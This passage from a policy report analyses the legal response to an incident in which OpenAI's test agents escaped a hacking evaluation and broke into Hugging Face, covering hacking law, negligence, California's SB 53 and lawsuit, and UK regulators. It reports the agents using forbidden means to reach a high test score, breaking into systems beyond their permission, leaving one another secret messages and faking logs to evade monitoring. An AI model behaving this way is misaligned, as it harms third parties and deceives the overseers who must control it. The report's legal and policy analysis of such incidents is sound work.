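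Leonard Bailey, who formerly ran the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. Bailey, who worked on charging policy, thinks the act is too narrow here, which is notable because security researchers have complained for years that it is too broad.

One possible reply relies on the act's recklessness provision, which punishes a person who recklessly damages a computer. But the provision applies only if that person also intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, so being reckless about the access isn't enough.

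In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next and disabled thousands of them. He had not meant to disable anything, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers without permission. On the known facts, OpenAI did not intend even the entry, so a prosecutor could not use the Morris ruling to make up for the missing intent.

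Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, offers a better argument. Kajunju told Johnson that after a second, third or fourth incident, a developer can no longer say it didn't know its agents could behave this way. Given OpenAI's late-May observations, this argument might apply even to the July break-in, if a court treated what one team saw as the knowledge of the whole company.

Still, knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from intending them to enter somebody's servers. Criminal courts often treat a result as known when it is practically certain, so the argument would grow stronger as escapes became more frequent. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. How close that comes to practical certainty depends on how many tests it ran.

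Victims can also sue under the act, but they too must prove a violation, so they face the same problem with intent. The act also expressly bars suits over the negligent design of software, and Hugging Face's complaint would be close to that.

Of the five links, the hacking law most likely fails at coverage. The obstacle is the word "intentionally" in the act, which would remain even if the Justice Department had twice as many computer-crime prosecutors. That makes the failure a design mismatch, though the evidence so far is only the act's wording and lawyers' opinions. No judge has had to decide whether the act covers a developer whose agents broke in on their own.

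### Negligence and employer liability

Civil liability is more promising because it usually doesn't require intent. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have to pay for the harm even if it had hired, trained and supervised that employee perfectly. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, "let the master answer". The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the rule doesn't apply to a model, because it makes an employer liable for a wrong its employee committed, and an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties it could breach.

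The rule has limits even for human staff. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. The agents at Hugging Face resembled the rough bouncer, since they were using forbidden means to get the high score that OpenAI had asked for. If the law treated models as employees, OpenAI would therefore probably be liable. It would probably not be liable for a model that pursued its own aim, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

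California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still use other defences, including that nobody could have foreseen the harm. AB 316 also doesn't make developers liable for what their models do in the way employers are liable for what their staff do, so a victim still has to prove that people at the company were careless.

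To do that, the victim must show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury that the law recognises, as the former FTC official Aaron Rieke told a congressional panel (Keith 2026, *Panel*). Weil, writing within days of OpenAI's admission, thought it would be hard to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable precautions. The obvious complaint was that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards, but that may have been reasonable, because nobody can measure a model's most dangerous abilities while the safeguards are on.

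OpenAI's August account gives a claimant much more evidence. Instead of arguing only that OpenAI ran a dangerous test, the claimant can argue that OpenAI restarted the test after its staff had seen agents getting online, and without the monitoring it was already using on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

American courts often assess this kind of complaint with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution whose cost, B, was lower than the chance of harm without it, P, times the size of the harm, L:

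B < PL.

Suppose monitoring the tests would have cost $1 million and removed a 5 percent chance of a $50 million loss. Then PL is $2.5 million, which is more than the $1 million cost (B), so skipping the monitoring was careless. These figures are invented, and a real claimant would struggle to find true ones because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about cost and risk. But OpenAI had already built the monitoring software, so B should be low.

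Courts can decide that a whole industry is careless, so OpenAI wouldn't necessarily escape liability by showing that its rivals have the same problem. In a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Hand's court held the owners liable for not carrying working radios that would have picked up the weather forecast, although most tug owners didn't supply them either. An industry's habits are still evidence of what is reasonable.

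The type of injury could be a bigger obstacle. California's courts generally don't let plaintiffs recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence. The state's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income after a gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face's losses seem to consist mainly of copied data, exposed credentials and staff time, so a judge would have to decide whether an intrusion into servers counts as damage to property.

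Product liability doesn't obviously fill the gap, because it mainly covers products a company puts on the market, and the model that led the attack was an internal prototype OpenAI never meant to release. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of states describes the model as one OpenAI "released". If that were accurate, product liability would be easier to argue.

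### The case for strict liability

Weil and Ohm both want AI developers to be strictly liable for certain harms, meaning they would have to pay however careful they had been. Courts already apply strict liability to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, because these activities stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Weil thinks frontier AI belongs in the same group. OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test, but the models still broke out.

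The rule would also spare claimants from having to establish what careful training of a frontier model looks like, which even developers don't fully know. Since the developer would pay in any case, it would have a reason to look for the cheapest way to reduce the risk, including during internal tests that most AI regulation ignores. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would partly achieve this by making the developer liable for conduct that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that no user or intermediary had intended the conduct or been negligent.

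The Hugging Face case now supports Weil's argument less than it did in July. Strict liability is best suited to harms that careful people cannot prevent, but OpenAI itself says ordinary monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. If that is right, negligence law may be enough to hold OpenAI responsible, at least once the evidence is public. The strongest remaining reason for strict liability is that most victims won't get a long, frank report from the defendant.

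No liability rule works well against harm so large that the developer can't pay for it. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $5 trillion of damage would pay for at most a fifth of it. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages after smaller incidents to reflect the uninsurable disaster the same conduct might have caused. The congressional panel discussed borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act, which set up insurance for nuclear accidents.

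### California v. OpenAI

Hugging Face is the obvious party to test negligence law, but Weil noted in July that it didn't seem inclined to sue. Its losses appear modest, and it has since worked closely with OpenAI, which gave it access to restricted models for its own defence. A lawsuit might be worth more to the public, as a precedent, than to Hugging Face. But private suits are left to those who were harmed, and they may decide that suing isn't worth the trouble.

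State officials moved faster. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, told OpenAI in early August to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena in the autumn, and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

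Bonta makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents get into other people's systems. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that harm or endanger a whole community.

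Both claims concern what OpenAI's managers knew, did and told the public, so a court does not have to decide what a model intended. Bonta says that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape while assuring the public that its testing was under strict control, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

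OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He also cited the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. This is a better defense against a charge of unusual recklessness than against a charge of deception, because other companies' problems don't make OpenAI's public statements more accurate.

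The nuisance claim is legally riskier. In 2017 a California appeals court held companies liable for nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing the danger, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioids and warned against extending the doctrine to products. The California precedent is more favorable to Bonta, but lead paint had already poisoned many children, and he has to rely much more on harm that has not happened yet. He argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

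The fines Bonta is asking for are too small to influence a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. The law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. Each defendant would owe about $200,000 if every one of the 80 or so incidents counts as a violation, or $1.75 million if every one of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack does.

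The court orders would matter more. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order setting conditions on how OpenAI tests its models would be close to safety regulation, under a statute that does not mention AI.

A victory for California would therefore support the non-enforcement explanation, but how strongly would depend on the legal grounds. If Bonta won only on deception, the ruling would establish that developers must tell the truth about their safety measures, but a developer that promised nothing could go on testing as before. If he won on nuisance or unfairness, the ruling would establish that developers have a duty to contain their models, which Californian officials could have enforced all along.

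A defeat for Bonta would be equally hard to interpret without the judge's reasons. If the court held that neither law covers unsafe testing, even assuming everything he alleges is true, that would be good evidence of a coverage gap. If it accepted his legal theory but found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, the law would have worked as intended. A settlement would leave the legal question open, although it might still change how OpenAI tests.

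The FTC, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, enforces a federal prohibition on unfair or deceptive practices. Ohm and Rieke both think it could apply here, for much the same reasons as California's law. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of that prohibition. It can order the company to change its practices and seek fines if the company disobeys, so an FTC case might do more to prevent future break-ins than to penalise this one.

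### The Hawley and Murphy bill

On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would directly address the intent problem. It would extend the hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to add reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block operators and developers from committing such offences.

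Under that standard, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its models could hack, since it was testing how well they could do it. The dispute would then be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in a negligence case. The bill would give prosecutors a law that applies, but they would still have to show what good containment requires.

"Reason to know" is also a low bar for a crime, because it would allow a conviction for what someone should have realised. Murphy has said that the heads of AI companies should face prison, while participants in the congressional panel warned against assuming that a developer is a criminal because its agent broke the law. Hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology, and Bailey doubts that amending them to cover such hacks would help.

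### Where control broke down

Nothing suggests that any public official knew before 10 July that OpenAI's agents had been getting online since May. A Californian court might have been able to order OpenAI to stop unsafe tests, under the same laws that Bonta is now using, but only if somebody had known enough to ask. After the break-in, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records and still couldn't identify the model behind them. If OpenAI had not come forward, there might be no defendant. Neither the hacking act nor negligence law requires a developer to report that its agents have escaped, whether or not California's frontier AI law required OpenAI to report this event.

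Once OpenAI had come forward, officials could use their ordinary powers of investigation, with some results. The figure of more than 80 incidents is public because OpenAI gave it to Bonta's office. The incidents are losses of control that the company reported, and most may have harmed nobody. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI still hasn't answered detailed questions about the extent of the problem.

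A lack of resources doesn't seem to have been the obstacle in California. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI's admission, and at least eight states were already suing the company over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. As of December 2026, no court has ruled on either of California's claims, and a ruling could take years. The FTC needed thirteen years to get a firm ruling that its old statute covered data security.

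It will also be hard to tell whether the lawsuit makes testing safer. Before Bonta sued, OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and began requiring monitoring for tests of its more capable models. If its agents escape less often in 2027, those changes may be the main reason. Comparing OpenAI with developers that haven't been sued would help, but only if those developers count escapes the same way and publish the figures.

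## California's frontier AI law and the incident it did not cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a recent law written for frontier models, helps test whether AI is hard to govern mainly because the laws are old. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Legislators listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers they had in mind. Six months after the law took effect, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and a state official concluded that the law had not required OpenAI to report the incident.

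### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to perform that many. The heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The main duties, from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, are these:

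| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a basic report with each new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | Large developers | The public |
| Summarise risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
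| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police |

In the framework, a developer describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results would call for safeguards, and how it decides whether to release a model. The state sets no standard for any of this, so a developer may write a weak framework. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it must follow its current framework, and it may not mislead the public about whether it does. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that a framework only discloses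 what a company intends to do, while managing catastrophic risk requires somebody to verify that the company does it.

A large developer that breaks these rules owes up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the money. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that hid a serious incident would break the law without risking the fine.

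### Why the break-in fell below the threshold

The definition of a critical safety incident relies on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but the damage was far below these thresholds.

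An event counts as a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four clauses:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the break-in, so the clause doesn't apply, whatever the agents reached on Hugging Face's servers.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. Hugging Face's known losses are nowhere near $1 billion.
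3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control, but again without a known injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This clause requires no injury, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow was right about the first three clauses, but the fourth is arguable.

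The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to avoid its monitoring. The clause excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. So the answer depends on whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody ordered, which is some evidence that it did. But they were after the answers to a test, and the act gives no method for measuring an increase in the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

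Snow also testified before the best evidence was public. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their findings about the agents in late August, the same month as OpenAI's fullest account. In September a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement doesn't explain how the office reads the fourth clause. If the office reads it too narrowly, part of the failure is non-enforcement, because a broader reading would have covered the break-in without an amendment.

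### Where the threshold came from

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was much stronger than SB 53. The bill, which legislators passed in 2024, would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen developers. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for repeat offences, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the fine for a first offence could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53.

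Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to intervene, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", and he vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that it applied strict standards to large models even in their most basic uses. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence and commissioned a group of experts to recommend some. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then based SB 53 on the group's June 2025 report.

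In July 2025 the new bill still defined incidents broadly. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shows that unauthorized access to a model's weights counted even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property". A model deceiving its developer counted even without proof of catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in a test designed to elicit it.

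By September legislators had limited the first two of those clauses to death or injury and added the catastrophic-risk condition to the third. The committee's analysis that month lists the limit to actual harm among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors, such as outside experts who test models, from the whistleblower protections.

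The July wording would probably have covered the break-in. Hugging Face lost private data and had to spend money responding, and the faked logs fit the deception clause. OpenAI would have had until about 4 August to report, 15 days after it finished tracing the intrusion to its own models.

But OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so a report in August might have added little. The wider wording could have made more difference before the attack. If the agent activity that OpenAI staff noticed in late May had counted as deceiving the developer, a report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI might not have recognised the activity as reportable.

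The expert group had pointed out that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses as well as accidents. SB 53 as enacted leaves out almost all near misses, because two of the four clauses that define a reportable incident require an injury and another requires a catastrophe.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in too. The bill's penalties for theft and property damage support that view, though Wiener is running for Congress and has an interest in being proved right. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. The warning signs appeared over about six weeks, and an auditor who came once a year could easily have missed them.

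### A mismatch that legislators chose

Extra staff at the Office of Emergency Services could not have made a loss of control reportable under a clause that requires an injury. This is a design mismatch, but the pacing problem doesn't explain it, because legislators had foreseen that an AI system might escape its developer and damage somebody's property. They had a clause that covered such a case, but removed property damage from it ten months before the break-in. On Bennett Moses's test, the people who wrote the rule are to blame, because it was weak from the start. Stanford Law School takes a similar view of the larger retreat from SB 1047, describing the bill's stronger parts as "politically rejected".

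There were good reasons to accept a narrow law, since the veto had shown that a stronger bill might never take effect. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, warned that without it developers could face growing pressure to cut back their voluntary safety programmes. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a company may not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days, that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the confidential summaries, and that $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error. The committee also quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that early rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

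These are better arguments against compulsory audits or shutdown controls than against reporting. Incident reports are one way for a government to get the evidence it lacks, so uncertainty about the risks is a reason to ask for more of them. SB 53 already exempts the reports from California's public records law and lets developers amend them as they learn more. The volume would also be manageable. Even if the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has admitted to had all happened in a single year, and it had reported every one, the state would have received fewer than two reports a week.

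When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That list leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the part of the law that failed. The department can only advise, so lowering the threshold would take another vote of the legislature.

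### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The duty to follow a published framework had its first public test in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards for such a model, such as measures to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

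OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, though OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous at all.

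The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official action over the release has since become public.

This looks more like non-enforcement than the state's response to the break-in does. The framework was binding, the attorney general could sue, and much of the evidence was in documents OpenAI had published. But ten months of silence doesn't prove neglect, because the attorney general may still be investigating or may have decided that OpenAI's interpretation was reasonable. SB 53 has a good-faith defence for misleading statements but not for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's wording required.

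The dispute also shows a problem with letting companies write the rules that bind them. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to promise less. The fine probably fails the deterrence condition, since delaying a major release could cost a leading developer far more than $1 million.

The same duty might apply to the break-in, although the reporting duty did not. Every large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, including models that get around oversight. California's Attorney General alleges in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of the published framework, the alleged failure would violate SB 53.

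Yet the complaint's title page cites only unfair-competition and nuisance law, perhaps because those laws allow court orders while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine. SB 53 could still matter in the case, since the Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on violations of other statutes.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Without compulsory audits, the state depends heavily on what companies choose to show. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the break-in only because OpenAI let them. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded.

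### Proposals to widen the law

In late August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

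That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring an injury or $1 billion in damage. The harm threshold was the main reason SB 53 did not cover the attack. Extending the law to unreleased models would make less difference, because SB 53 already applies to incidents from a developer's internal use of a frontier model.

OpenAI's wording would also leave gaps. It would not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any confidential information. Nor would it cover an attack on the developer itself, although California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether legislators could act in time.

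In November *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), argued that California still needed to improve incident reporting so that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen the system for evaluating and assessing models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They say the state must also decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later rules.

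Their criticism of the reporting carries extra weight because some of them have ties to the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The legislature passed it with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million before signing it in December 2025. The shorter deadline would have made little difference to the break-in, because OpenAI disclosed it quickly. The deadline also applies only to reportable incidents, and the California committee described the original New York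 bill's definition of an incident as similar to SB 53's.

Illinois's SB 315 adds the independent audits that California dropped. An auditor could have checked whether OpenAI had followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so state officials would not have had to rely on a watchdog group's reading of public documents. But an audit requirement alone would not have made the break-in reportable.

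## The United Kingdom: existing regulators with existing powers

The British government has so far left AI to its existing regulators, each working in its own field under existing laws, whereas California wrote a new law for frontier models. This makes the United Kingdom the most direct test of whether existing institutions are enough.

### The regulators and the testing institute

At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch AI, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three of these regulators gave evidence on 4 February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. The uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), is a good account of how the system works.

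The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act, which prohibits discrimination by employers and service providers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which applies whenever anyone processes personal data, including when a developer trains a model on it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against an estimated 150,000 services, such as social media platforms, search engines and pornography sites.

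Andrew Breeze of Ofcom argued for this arrangement using two analogies. He said that if AI resembles electricity, governments should leave it to the regulators of the sectors it affects most, but if it resembles medicines, it needs something more specific. The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, added that "AI is not one thing", since the term covers both facial recognition cameras and general models such as ChatGPT.

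The government also has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak set up as prime minister in November 2023. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before their release, but only if the developer agrees. Unlike the European Commission's AI Office, it has no legal right to access a model.

### Money and discrimination

At the hearing, Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked the three regulators whether they needed more resources, expertise, powers or clarity. Stephenson said the EHRC's problem in dealing with AI bias was "less about powers" than about capacity, because the EHRC can already demand the data behind a system that shows signs of discriminating.

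The EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. Stephenson put the loss in value at 35 percent. On that figure, the EHRC would now need about £26.3 million to match its 2012 purchasing power. It has also taken on extra work, such as overseeing employers' reports on the gender pay gap.

In one case the EHRC supported, an Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because the facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. The law protected him, but his only effective remedy was to go to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support. With £17.1 million in funding, the EHRC can pay for few such cases.

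The complaint about a lack of resources came mainly from Stephenson, although Computer Weekly reported it as one the regulators shared. Breeze said Ofcom's biggest challenge was the pace of change, and that Ofcom had the resources to meet it, including about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. William Malcolm of the ICO said his office could always do more with more resources, but worked within its budget. He also said it had the powers it needed, and would soon be able to compel witnesses and make companies pay for technical reports on their systems.

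Regulators' statements about their own powers are weak evidence, and these three had a particular reason to call their powers sufficient, because the committee was openly considering a new AI regulator that might have taken over some of their work. Stephenson's claim about money is easier to trust because anyone can check the budget. But nobody has yet tested whether more money would reduce discrimination by AI systems, and the small cost-of-living increase that the EHRC expected for the next financial year won't show whether it would.

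The shortage looks like a political choice. Restoring the EHRC's purchasing power would cost about £9 million a year, a small sum for a national government. Ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before the last spending review, but Stephenson said they never did so with the EHRC.

More money would not solve the whole problem, because people can complain about a biased system only if they know it was used on them. Stephenson also thought that some public services might need additional regulation. The tax authority, for example, had used AI to look for people still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 percent of the cases it flagged, the claimant had not left for good. Some may have flown out and come home across the Irish land border, so the travel data did not record their return.

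### No power before release

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, preferred the comparison with medicines. She said that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator, and asked whether any of the three regulators could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product. Stephenson said that the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that it had "no veto as such". Breeze had already said that Ofcom's powers apply to how companies deploy and use AI, and later said that they do not cover the development of the underlying models.

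These concessions are stronger evidence than the assurances because they helped the case for a rival regulator. A bigger budget would not remove the limit they describe, because Ofcom has to wait until a dangerous model reaches a service it regulates.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Discrimination often becomes visible only when an organisation uses a system on real people, and sometimes the software is only part of the cause. Stephenson noted that police in London had used live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations, which no test of the software before release would have revealed. A law that applies after deployment suits such cases fairly well, but it is much less suited to a model that can find and exploit security flaws. Criminals could use such a model within days of release, and nobody can recall it if the developer has published the weights.

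Ofcom's powers also have gaps after release. Some AI chatbots and image generators do not fall squarely within the Online Safety Act. Ofcom also has no power over false information that is legal, unless it meets the act's definition of content harmful to children. This second gap was deliberate, not the result of technology changing faster than the law. Breeze told the committee that Parliament "explicitly decided" not to cover legal content that harms only adults.

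Data protection law raises a different problem. It gives people a right to have their data deleted, but Malcolm said what a model has learned from the data cannot be deleted, so regulators must decide which filters or blocks would be adequate substitutes. The ICO or a court could settle this uncertainty about an existing rule. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the ICO told the inquiry that it did not consider AI's challenges to privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation".

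### The committee's conclusion

The Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed with the regulators' more reassuring answers. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many laws may apply to AI and many regulators enforce them, but no single body coordinates them, so some people who are harmed cannot get redress. The committee also objected that developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations deploying their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. New York's law on hiring algorithms likewise puts its duties on employers, not vendors.

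The report makes 20 recommendations, by the count in Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The main ones, as the committee summarised them in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), would have Parliament pass an AI bill that would:

- ban uses that are incompatible with human rights, possibly including subliminal techniques and some profiling, after a public consultation on the details
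- require prior approval for other systems that pose a high risk to human rights
- make everyone in the supply chain, including developers, check for unacceptable risks, with heavier duties where the risk is graver
- oblige organisations to disclose when and how they use AI systems that significantly affect people
- create a single independent regulator that could write codes of practice, monitor harms and punish wrongdoing.

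Most of these problems need legislation to fix, but the lack of coordination may not. Four regulators, including Ofcom and the ICO, already meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The EHRC is not a member, though it has worked with the forum on one project about fairness in AI. Breeze said the forum was willing to add members if it spotted a gap, but four was about right because larger groups are harder to coordinate. The existing members could therefore bring in the EHRC without waiting for Parliament, if they wanted to and the EHRC could spare the staff.

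The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, was already committed to tighter law. Six days before the report came out, he was due to present a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. His position is a reason to give the committee's evidence more weight than its wording, but the evidence on prior approval came from the regulators themselves.

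The government had two months to reply. *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the campaign group Privacy International's account of its part in the inquiry, reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

### Claude Mythos 5.1

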